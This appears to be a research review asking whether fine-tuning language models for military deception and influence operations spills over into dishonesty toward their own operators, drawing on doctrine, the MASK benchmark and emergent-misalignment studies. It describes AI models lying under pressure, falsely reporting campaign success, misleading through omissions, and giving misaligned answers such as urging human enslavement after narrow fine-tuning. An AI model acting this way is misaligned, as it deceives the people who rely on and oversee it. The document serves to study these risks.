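# Training language models for military deception and influence operations: does it make them less honest with their operators?

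## Military deception, influence operations and what they ask of a language model

Military deception means misleading an adversary's decision-makers so that they act to one's own advantage. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, using true or false messages. Psychological operations are the military form of influence operations. Much of this work is writing, including cover stories (false accounts prepared in advance to hide an activity's real purpose), scripts for fake radio traffic, leaflets and social media posts. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write these quickly and in many languages, and armed forces have begun to ask for models that do.

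The people who run such a model and their organisation, together called its operators, also rely on it to tell them the truth. They may have it summarise intelligence, compare plans or judge whether a campaign worked, and they act on the answers. The target is the adversary commander or foreign audience the model is meant to mislead. Training a model to mislead targets might also make it less honest with its operators, an outcome called spillover.

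No published experiment appears to test whether training a language model for military deception or influence operations makes it less honest with its operators. The existing research is on how trained behaviour spreads from one setting to another, and any application of its results to military use is an inference. Weighing that research requires knowing what the military work consists of, whom it may deceive, and what would count as deceiving an operator.

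### Deception and psychological operations in US doctrine

The American services share a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012). It defines military deception as actions that deliberately mislead the decision-makers of an adversary's armed forces, a paramilitary force or a violent extremist organisation, and so cause them to act, or fail to act, in ways that help the friendly mission. The Joint Chiefs have since revised the manual. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) dated the newest edition it knew of to 2017. The summary of changes in a later edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, lists a fuller analysis of prohibited deception and some altered definitions, so planners today may use slightly different wording from the 2012 text.

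Military deception is defined by what it makes the enemy do, so changing an enemy general's beliefs is not enough. Planners think in three steps: what the target sees, what he concludes, and what he then does. The plan centres on a "deception story", a short narrative of what the target should take to be the real situation. The Joint Chiefs want the story to be believable, verifiable through several channels, consistent with what the target already knows, and within the friendly force's apparent abilities. Ideally it reads like the adversary's own intelligence estimate. Rather than send it to the target directly, planners usually leave it where the enemy's intelligence collectors will find it and pass it up.

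Two of the manual's historical cases show that military deception can rely on physical forces or on imitating how soldiers talk. In the 1991 Gulf War, nearly 17,000 US Marines waited on ships off Kuwait while the ground attack came overland, and the threat of a landing tied down at least seven Iraqi divisions. Before the Normandy invasion of 1944, a unit called the 5th Wireless Group simulated the radio traffic of whole formations on exercise. Its writers listened to real exercises in Yorkshire and off the Scottish coast, then wrote scripts with missed phrases, requests for repetition and people talking over each other, because traffic that was too clean would have sounded false. This kind of careful imitation is close to what a language model already does.

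Psychological operations are defined separately from military deception. *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), a December memo from the Secretary of War, describes them as planned operations that convey "selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately their behaviour in ways that favour the Department of War's objectives. (From 2010 until that memo, the official term was military information support operations, or MISO, and older documents still use it.) According to the 2012 deception manual, the products of these operations are generally truth-based. The manual's explanation is that the law does not require this, but an audience that catches the military lying will not believe its next message. Deception, by contrast, contains falsehoods and "need only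 be believable".

Practice has not always followed the manual. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* recounts a 2024 Reuters investigation into a clandestine US campaign in which Pentagon-run accounts called the Chinese Sinovac vaccine "fake", although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. The distinction still matters somewhat for training data, because psychological operations products written to doctrine consist mostly of true statements, selected and arranged, while deception plans contain a good deal of plain falsehood.

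Doctrine also limits whom the military may deceive. Under the 2012 manual, planners may not aim a deception at Congress, the American public or the country's news media, or use one to mislead or sway them, openly or indirectly. The Army's 2019 manual, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, adds the US Government to the list and requires legal staff to review every deception activity. The news article *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that the Marine Corps kept the same prohibitions in its 2024 doctrine, along with a ban on exploiting protected symbols such as the Red Cross. The law of armed conflict also forbids perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in a protected status in order to betray it, for instance by feigning surrender.

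All of these rules concern the targets of a deception. A short passage in the 2012 manual is closer to the question of honesty with operators. It advises commanders to protect the quality of the information their own side uses and to keep staffs from mistaking the force's deception efforts for accurate information. So military planners worried about deception misleading their own headquarters well before anyone proposed having a machine write it. They were concerned with human confusion, but a model that writes the deception might also misinform the headquarters.

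### What armed forces want from language models

US Special Operations Command has been the most explicit. Its wish list of technology to buy within five to seven years, which The Intercept quoted in August 2025, includes "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to increase the scale of influence operations. (An LLM is a large language model, and an agentic system takes actions over many steps with little human instruction.) The command wants software that reads what people post online, analyses the situation and replies with messages that fit the operation's aims. The software should also "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that other messages can cite. If a person or group tries to discredit the messages, it should be able to look into their profiles and networks and tailor a message to them.

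The command also wants to rehearse campaigns on agent-based replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually on models of entire societies. This matters a great deal for how one could train a model, because a simulated audience can be used to score how persuasive messages are, thousands of times an hour, without anyone posting anything.

The command's spokesman told The Intercept that all its AI capabilities require human oversight and decision-making, and that its internet operations do not target the American public. In the same article, Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council director for emerging technology, said he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid on Wednesday from the east instead of Tuesday from the west. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worried that American planners who rely on a model to understand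 a country they know little about may be told "what they already want to hear". Brooking was describing flattery, which general-purpose models already produce without any training in deception. A claim that such training spills over into dishonesty with operators therefore needs evidence of something beyond that baseline.

The research organisation RAND gives a wider inventory of needs in *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025). Its researchers interviewed experts (18, by the count of UNDEF, Argentina's defence university) and held a workshop. They found little investment, no department-wide plan and scattered purchases. Following joint doctrine, they also grouped the tasks for generative AI into three. The first is understanding the information environment, meaning who the relevant actors are and what they might do. The second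 is supporting decisions by drafting products, planning operations and testing messages. The third is carrying out the operation and then assessing whether it had the intended effect.

Only the finished messages from these tasks go to a target. The audience analysis, plans, test results and assessments go to staff officers who will act on them. Most of the output of an influence model of the kind RAND describes would therefore go to its operators, including assessments of its own performance. RAND's brief lists hallucination (false output that a model produces without any apparent purpose) among the technical risks, and it mentions the lack of user training several times. It does not raise the possibility that a model might mislead its users more systematically.

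The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) is a hostile news article, but it quotes RAND's full report at length. Some of the quoted needs are modest, such as translating a technical manual. Others are plainly deceptive. Tactical units want to clone voices, for example to mimic an enemy commander and get his soldiers to surrender. Planners also described a "sandbox" where they could test messages on a chatbot that uses public information about a target audience to stand in for it. Small units want tools that run on a stand-alone laptop without internet, which points toward models that the military holds and can modify itself rather than a commercial service that the vendor controls.

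The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Major George Wasickanin, a US Army public affairs officer writing in his own name, describes the Army's merger of its psychological operations and information operations branches. The first 44 students to take the new curriculum graduated on 2 April 2026. The course has shifted from messaging for large populations to how an enemy commander makes decisions and how to disrupt them, which brings psychological operations much closer to deception as doctrine defines it. It also uses artificial intelligence to "help generate relevant solutions at speed", though Wasickanin does not specify the tools. On 7 May, Soldier Systems' *The Invisible Front* (2026) reported that soldiers of the 7th Psychological Operations Battalion took "experimental AI systems" to a training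 rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

### Three ways to get the work done

RAND's brief, Wasickanin's article and The Intercept's account of the wish list leave open how anyone would get a model to do this work. The three main ways of doing so carry different risks for the operator.

The cheapest of the three routes is prompting. A staff officer tells a general model who the audience is, what is really happening, and what the audience should believe instead. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, so the model learns nothing that could carry over to later conversations. The effect on its honesty within the same conversation is less clear, because the instruction to deceive stays in the model's input when the officer goes on to ask for honest advice. A commercial model may also refuse the job, which gives armed forces a reason to consider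 the other two routes.

In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples of the output they want. Each example pairs an input *x*, such as a description of a convoy and an instruction to hide its purpose, with a desired output *y*, such as a finished cover story. The training procedure adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce

−Σ log p_θ(y | x),

which means making the desired texts more probable given their inputs. Here the change is permanent and affects every later conversation to some degree. The procedure also carries no label for why the text was false. If the examples include the officer's order and the true plan, a model could in principle learn "write falsehoods for outsiders when an officer asks for them". If the examples contain only finished deceptive texts, then nothing in the data separates an authorised falsehood from any other. Developers have already fine-tuned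 for the military in a general way, as the company EdgeRunner AI has done with an open model. RAND, for its part, notes that units buy commercial tools and modify them in-house, and that the repositories of training data need protection.

The last route is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs according to their results. For influence work, the obvious result to reward is a change of belief. Suppose a simulated villager rates the statement "the army will leave by spring" at 40 out of 100 before reading a message and at 52 afterwards. The reward is 52 − 40 = 12. A different message moves him from 40 to 65 and gets a reward of 25. Training then adjusts the weights so that messages like the second become more common. The reward does not depend on whether the message is true. A developer can subtract a penalty for each false claim, which would suit psychological operations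 that follow the truth-based doctrine but would defeat the purpose of military deception.

No public document shows a US military programme that trains a model in this way, but the wish list contains the parts of such a programme. According to RAND passages quoted by The Sociable, planners care more about behaviour than attitudes, and the effects of real campaigns often lag. Both points help explain why a simulated audience would tempt developers. A reward that arrives months late is of little use for training, while a replica of the audience responds immediately. But the model would then learn what persuades the replica, which may not persuade people.

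RAND researchers recommend that the department buy broadly useful tools such as ChatGPT centrally, and that individual units acquire tools specific to influence work, such as the Army's Ghost Machine, which lets soldiers use cheap technology to mimic and influence enemy troops. If fine-tuning for deception does make a model less honest, keeping that model separate would limit the harm to the influence staff. They would still be exposed, because they would have good reason to ask the same model how their campaign is going.

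### What honesty toward operators means

Honesty is saying what one believes to be true, whether or not it is accurate. An officer who reports in good faith that a bridge is intact, when it collapsed an hour ago, is honest but inaccurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard philosophical definition of lying to language models. A model lies when it makes a statement *S* that differs from its belief *B*, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe *S*. Ren and colleagues use "belief" and "intent" in a modest sense that does not depend on claims about an inner life. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They do not measure intent separately, but build it into the situations, so that anyone writing the text in question would be writing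 it to mislead somebody.

The useful word in that definition is "receiver". Suppose an engineer battalion is moving bridging equipment toward a river that its division means to cross in four days. The deception planner, who is the model's operator, tells the model this and orders a press notice saying the convoy is part of a routine exercise. The model writes the notice. *S* and *B* differ, and the notice will be a lie once it is published, but its receiver is the enemy's intelligence service. The planner ordered the falsehood, knows it is false and is not misled. The model has therefore deceived on its operator's behalf while being entirely honest with the operator.

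Suppose the planner asks whether the notice conflicts with anything already public, and the model, having found a conflicting road-closure announcement, answers that there is no conflict. This is plainly dishonest, because the model makes a false statement that the operator is meant to believe. In a second case, the planner asks what could expose the story, and the model lists the weather and talkative drivers but leaves out a newspaper photograph of the pontoons. Everything on the list is true, but the planner still comes away believing something the model had reason to think false. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission becomes dishonest when the operator is relying on the model for a complete answer and the gap will foreseeably mislead. In a third case, the model runs a messaging campaign for two weeks, finds no shift in opinion in its own data, and reports that the campaign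 is working. This kind of false report may be the most likely of the three to matter in practice, because often only the model has processed the data.

As a working definition, a model is honest toward its operators if it does not try to make them believe something it takes to be false, whether through false statements, misleading omissions or false reports about its own work. Text it writes for a target on the operators' orders does not count as dishonesty toward them.

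The definition is easy to apply when one person gives the order and reads the reply, but military organisations are rarely that simple. Deception in particular depends on keeping most of one's own side uninformed. Under the strict need-to-know rule in the 2012 manual, only a few people see the entire deception plan, and others learn limited portions of it. In the Gulf War case, the sailors and Marines offshore had expected to fight, and learned only when the ground war began that the landing would not immediately go ahead.

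A supply sergeant might use the same model as the deception planner but have no clearance for the plan. If he asks why the convoy is heading for the river, the model could reply that it cannot discuss the convoy's purpose. It would then be withholding information openly, without giving him a false belief. It could also give him the cover story as fact. The planners might well prefer this, because the sergeant would learn from a refusal that there is something to hide and may mention it to others. According to the manual, the mere existence of a deception operation can give away real intentions. Officers have told cover stories to their own troops for this reason.

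Still, under the definition above the second answer is dishonest toward an operator. The sergeant is a direct user who relies on the answer, perhaps to decide how much fuel to send, and the model has told him something it takes to be false so that he will believe it. A superior's authorisation settles who is responsible for the lie, but the sergeant has still been deceived. The authorisation does matter for measuring spillover, which means dishonesty that nobody ordered, so an experimenter would have to count it separately from lies told on orders. An armed force that wants a model to lie to its own users on orders should recognise that it is asking for a model that has practised telling them false things.

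The other hard case is a draft that reaches the wrong reader. A staff officer finds the model's unmarked draft notice in a shared folder and enters "routine engineer exercise" into the division's daily report. The Joint Chiefs warned commanders about this kind of confusion, and it is more likely when the deception is well written, because a story that reads like an intelligence estimate can mislead friendly readers too. The division now holds a false belief that originated with the model, but the model told the officer nothing and did not write the notice for him. Whoever left the draft unmarked is at fault, and the remedy is labelling and access control.

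The verdict changes if the officer asks the model to check the daily report for errors. If the planner's order is still in its input, the model can see the true plan, and it would be lying to him if it confirmed the "routine exercise". If it is working in a new session with only the folder to go on, it will probably confirm the entry, but that would be an honest mistake. The officer would see the same answer in both cases, so any test of honesty toward operators has to first establish what the model believed.

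### How the MASK benchmark measures honesty

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of honesty measure accuracy, because they check a model's answers against the facts. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares a model's answers with each other. Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI wrote 1,500 test cases and published 1,000, keeping the rest back to detect models that had merely been fitted to the test.

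Each MASK case has a proposition with a blank, the true value, neutral questions that ask for that value directly, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. One proposition is "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", and the true value is 11.4%. The rest of this example uses invented wording but follows MASK's steps.

1. The tester asks neutrally, "What was the poverty rate in the United States in 2020?", and does so three times. The model answers 11.4% each time. Its belief *B* is therefore 11.4%. Had the answers varied, the tester would have recorded "no belief" and could not have counted a lie.
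2. The tester then applies pressure. The model receives instructions to act as press officer for a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty, and a request for a statement that includes the 2020 rate. It writes that the rate "fell to just 4%". Its statement *S* is 4%.
3. A second language model reads both texts and extracts the two values, and a simple program compares them. Since 4 ≠ 11.4, the case counts as a lie.

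MASK uses the true value only for a separate accuracy score, not to decide whether the model lied. A model that believed the poverty rate was 9% and wrote 9% in the press statement would be honest but inaccurate. A model that wrote only that poverty is a complex matter would count as evasive, which MASK does not treat as lying. The honesty score is one minus the share of cases in which the model lied, so a model can score well by being evasive. When the missing value is yes or no, the tester adds two indirect questions to make sure the model's belief is more than a lucky guess.

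Ren and colleagues checked the pipeline against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and its verdicts agreed in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it had lied, after the fact and with the pressure removed. Its answers matched the pipeline's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This agreement is good enough to show that the method measures something real, but the method is too coarse to detect a change of a few percentage points on a small set of questions. The lying rates they tabulated for ten models in early 2025 ranged from 27% to 63%.

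For the military question, the problem with MASK is again that it doesn't separate lies the model tells the user from text it writes, at the user's request, that could deceive somebody else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt, including "disinformation generation", in which the tester asks the model to produce misinformation. MASK counts compliance as a lie, but under the definition of honesty toward operators it is an ordered falsehood. A model fine-tuned for influence work would presumably comply nearly every time, so its overall MASK score would fall sharply even if it never misled an operator.

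Another kind, "situation-provided facts", closely matches the case of the supply sergeant. The system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) gives it private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. "Doubling down" tests whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already told. These two kinds are much closer to what an operator would want to know about. Reporting them separately, before and after training for deception, would give far more information about spillover than the single score does.

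Ren and colleagues' method would still cover two of the three breaches described above poorly. It deliberately excludes lies of omission and counts only explicit falsehoods, and its propositions concern facts about the world, whereas a false report of success concerns the model's own work. The method could be extended to cover false reports of success. A tester would give the model the log of a campaign that had no effect, ask neutrally how many people changed their minds, and then ask again while posing as a colonel who has promised his general good news.

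A last limitation is that MASK can miss deception training that also changes a model's answers to neutral questions. MASK treats those answers as the model's beliefs and detects lying when the model says something different under pressure. If both answers are false in the same way, MASK classifies the model as honest but mistaken, even though an operator who asked it about the campaign would still get a false answer.

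## The view that learning to deceive changes the whole model

On one view, a model cannot learn to deceive only some people. This view holds that fine-tuning a model on cover stories mainly teaches it to be a deceptive speaker, and that it then answers as that speaker everywhere, including when a staff officer asks whether last week's leaflets had any effect.

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text by careful reporters, careless ones, propagandists and swindlers. The model predicts a passage better if it infers from the opening lines what sort of person is writing. Further training then makes a helpful and mostly honest assistant the default writer. Fine-tuning on deceit supplies thousands of texts that this assistant would seldom produce. The model could learn them as a narrow rule, such as "give false reasons for convoy movements".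 It could also shift toward a writer who deceives, a single change that would make all of the examples more probable.

A small calculation shows how quickly training on deceptive text could change the whole model. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to its speaker being honest and 1% to its speaker being deceptive, and each training example is 20 times more likely to come from a deceptive speaker. One example moves the odds of deceptive to honest from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Three examples move them to 8,000:99, about 99%. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than performing this calculation. The argument depends on the text being much more likely to come from a deceptive speaker than an honest one. If an honest assistant would have written the same text, say because an officer entitled to order it had done so, the factor is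 close to 1 instead of 20, and thousands of examples would barely change the odds.

### Insecure code

Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly more broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, without comment or warning (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Nature, 2026). As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

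The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded answers that made no sense. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

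Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests produced anything similar, so the cause is not simply that any fine-tuning makes a model less restrained. The same insecure code also had no such effect when users had asked for it, and the opposing view builds on this result.

Betley and colleagues also tested for deception, but this part of their evidence is weaker. They report that the insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and Machiavelli, which tests whether it breaks ethical norms in social situations. They also report that the insecure-code models were more willing to deceive, but the article gives no rates for any of these tests. TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, so a low score could mean lying or plain error. Most of the striking answers to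 the open questions are openly vicious. A headquarters would quickly notice a planning assistant that praised the enslavement of humanity, but a slightly false campaign report could go unnoticed for months.

A second experiment is closer to how an armed force might prepare training data. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 examples contained only numbers, with no lies or advice, although 666 and 911 appeared suspiciously often. A model fine-tuned on them still gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples. If this holds for deception, an officer would be most at risk of being deceived when asking for a staff report in the same format as the press notices used to train the model.

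Betley and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, since that training gives the model a clear picture of good behaviour to reverse. They repeated the experiment on the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not had that training. The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so they embedded each question in a request to write a small web application. They also filtered the answers much more strictly, because many were harmless apart from their insecure code. The base model still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the assistant version did with the same wrapping. They advise caution about the exact rates, because an answer such as a web page that pops up "join my cult" counts as both insecure code and misalignment. Still, the result suggests that the role was already available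 after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Better pretraining may not prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models pretrained on text that portrayed AI differently. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

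### Honesty under pressure

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured dishonesty more directly. They used datasets of code, mathematics and medical questions, each with about 5,000 to 10,000 examples and in correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions. For example, the severely wrong answer to a parent worried about a child's allergic reaction recommends a spoonful of honey. They fine-tuned three open models on these data: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 32 billion. They then tested the models on parts of MASK. In a further experiment they used financial and legal advice.

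The most relevant part of MASK is again the set of questions that include the facts in the prompt. In one question, the system prompt states that Everest is the highest mountain but adds that the model's annual bonus depends on promoting the region around K2. When the user asked which mountain is the highest, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on wrong medical advice answered K2.

The table gives the honesty scores on this part of MASK, in percent, first after training on correct answers and then after training on wrong ones (severely wrong ones for the Qwen models). Before any fine-tuning, the three models scored 47.8, 58.8 and 32.1.

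| Subject of the training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.9 → 34.3 | 62.8 → 36.5 | 37.6 → 20.1 |
| Medicine | 55.1 → 38.0 | 74.5 → 32.5 | 19.8 → 27.0 |
| Finance | 49.3 → 15.0 | 64.2 → 18.3 | 39.1 → 12.8 |
| Law | 52.6 → 11.7 | 65.7 → 16.8 | 39.1 → 9.5 |

Scores fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and most of the falls were large. Insecure code lowered Qwen3's score on these questions from 35.4 to 28.5 but raised Qwen2.5's from 43.1 to 53.3.

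The results on the "disinformation" part of MASK, where the tester asks for a false text, are much less consistent. Training on insecure code cut Llama's honesty score there from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. Hu and colleagues mention this reversal and say that the overall trend holds. Their tables show far larger reversals in the Qwen models. Qwen3's score rose from 36.8 after training on correct mathematics to 88.0 after severely wrong mathematics, and it reached the maximum of 100 after severely wrong medical advice.

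A model that recommends honey for a severe allergic reaction has probably not become perfectly honest. It may have become evasive or inconsistent, which MASK does not count as lying, but this is a guess, since Hu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The reversal matters less for the military question, where the model is ordered to write such falsehoods.

Their second measure was DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An answer counts as deceptive when the reasoning agrees with what the model says in a neutral setting but the final answer contradicts it. Llama's overall deception rate was 34.46% after training on severely wrong medical advice and 22.16% after training on correct medical advice. Hu and colleagues call this an increase of "nearly 35%", but the gap of 12.3 percentage points is an increase of about 55% on the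 lower rate. Only dividing by the higher rate gives a figure near 35% (about 36%), so the paper understates the increase.

Other comparisons make the effect look smaller. The untuned Llama model had a deception rate of 26.94%, so part of the gap arises because training on correct medical advice made the model more honest. Compared with the untuned model, the rise is 7.5 points. Training on severely insecure code left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.79%. In Qwen2.5, training on severely wrong mathematics gave a slightly lower rate than training on correct mathematics. With about 180 scenarios, a gap of 12.3 points is about 22 answers, so these results support a moderate effect from some kinds of bad data rather than a general law.

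Hu and colleagues' most quoted result is that a very small share of bad data can make a model less honest. They mixed wrong medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. With 1% bad data, or roughly 100 examples, Qwen2.5's honesty on the provided-facts questions was 25% lower than the untuned model's and more than 30% lower than that of a model trained on the ordinary examples alone. For Llama, they describe a smaller decline of 8% in the text, but their detailed table gives a score of 50.4 with 1% bad data, which is above the untuned model's 47.8 and below the 62.8 of the model trained on clean data. The 1% result is therefore clear in one small model but depends on the baseline in the other. On DeceptionBench, Llama showed no clear rise in deception until the share of bad examples reached 30%.

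Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, state that 1–5% contamination is enough to trigger dishonesty across subjects. Their report comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as Hu and colleagues' and shares several researchers with it, so it is not independent confirmation. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI work cited by Betley and colleagues, in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training examples before broad misalignment appeared. The two findings may be compatible, since open malice and lying under pressure are different behaviours and the models differ too. But an armed force couldn't treat either number as a safe limit for its own data.

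Hu and colleagues found no systematic loss of ability in the contaminated models, so a military buyer would not detect the change by testing general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

### Larger and newer models

Two studies from 2026 extend the evidence beyond small models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to open questions from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The drop in honesty was much smaller than the rise in misaligned answers, and the model was already far from honest under pressure before the fine-tuning.

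Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison, with eight open models and thirteen datasets of the kind known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored eight behaviours separately, deception among them, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

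Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change and a Δ of 1 means the worst possible rate.

By this measure, deception averaged over the datasets rose in every model, with Δ between 0.33 and 0.64 in seven of the eight. Because the base rates were already between 46% and 70%, the Δ values make the shifts look larger than they are. A Δ of 0.425, the value for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, would raise a model's deception rate from 60% to 77%. That would still be a serious deterioration for a headquarters that relies on what the model tells it.

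The eighth model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, barely changed, with a Δ of 0.005. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this is due to the training method rather than any special resistance in the model. They used LoRA, a common technique that needs relatively little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Because of this model's unusual design, the add-on did not reach much of the network. They also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the variation.

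Their results also show that a model can pass the standard test for emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues' eight questions, and still have become more deceptive. Training on one dataset of wrong mathematics produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet deception rose by 0.31. The test predicted deception less well than it predicted any of the other seven behaviours.

### Signs of a persona inside the model

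These results show that bad behaviour spreads, but not why. The persona explanation is about what happens inside the model, so researchers can test it by reading the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. If a deceptive persona corresponds to a pattern in those numbers, then fine-tuning on bad examples should strengthen the pattern, and changing the pattern directly should change the behaviour.

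Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found such a pattern in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One of the features that grew stronger after training on insecure code was for a "toxic persona", and it then became active on requests unrelated to code. They also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice in many subjects, and after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the insecure code had switched the model into a role than if it had damaged what the model knows.

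*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas people use to get around a model's safeguards, and it weakened features tied to the assistant's identity. Directly strengthening a single feature in a healthy model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in the opposite direction returned misaligned models nearly to normal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the behaviour.

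Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same content did. If the same holds for deception, an archive of historical cover plans may be safer training material than a large set of synthetic ones. But an armed force would probably want the synthetic set, because real deception plans are few and secret.

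The experiment with Llama 3.3 adds evidence that the bad training left the model's internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers in place but changed which side the model tended toward. The researchers took the direction in the activations that corresponds to honesty in the healthy model and added it to the misaligned model's activations. This raised the MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the healthy model's original score. The correction worked less well on the open questions, where 24.2% of answers remained misaligned.

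Researchers disagree about how to describe the persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning revises the model's estimate of what kind of author is producing the data, which is similar to the calculation at the start of this section. It cites Su and colleagues, who found that data written in a consistent character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than data that was merely wrong. This is a concern for military use because good deception data would come from a skilled and consistent deceiver.

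*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the model gets worse at telling personas apart. After harmful fine-tuning, models answering questionnaires in character gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent when asked the same question again. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, the internal differences between personas also shrank to fewer dimensions. A model that has become a deceiver may systematically mislead headquarters staff, whereas one that confuses its roles may put the press office's version into a staff report. Such errors would serve no consistent purpose, and officers might find them easier to catch.

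It is also unclear whether a single persona explains everything such a model does. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory of persona selection does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. Even a clear rise in false statements does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a strategy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and not what it believes, so training a model to lie may only give it a reflex. A reflexive lie could still mislead an officer, but it would be less dangerous than one the model chose because he was least likely to check it.

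### Falsehoods the model recognises as false

Bad medical advice and insecure code are both harmful and false, and either property could cause the trouble. A cover story about a convoy is false but harms nobody who reads it in the training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated the two properties by fine-tuning models on harmless falsehoods.

Researchers prompted a model for wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then sorted the answers by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a severely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, separately on each group and then asked the resulting models unrelated questions. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from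 4% after the mildest errors to over 60% after the worst. Misalignment also tended to rise with severity in the other three subjects. The traits that grew most inside the models were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

After this training, the model wrote wrong answers to open questions but still gave the right answers more probability in a multiple-choice format. It had learned to state things that it still, in some measurable sense, treated as false, and the size of this gap correlated with the misalignment.

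Their second experiment changed one fact at a time, using twelve recent events on which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. To produce the false training answers, they either told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, or described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on questions and answers. For eleven of the twelve facts, the answers from the model told to assert a falsehood caused more misalignment than the answers from the coherent world. Models trained on the coherent version mostly came to believe the story. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of either dataset.

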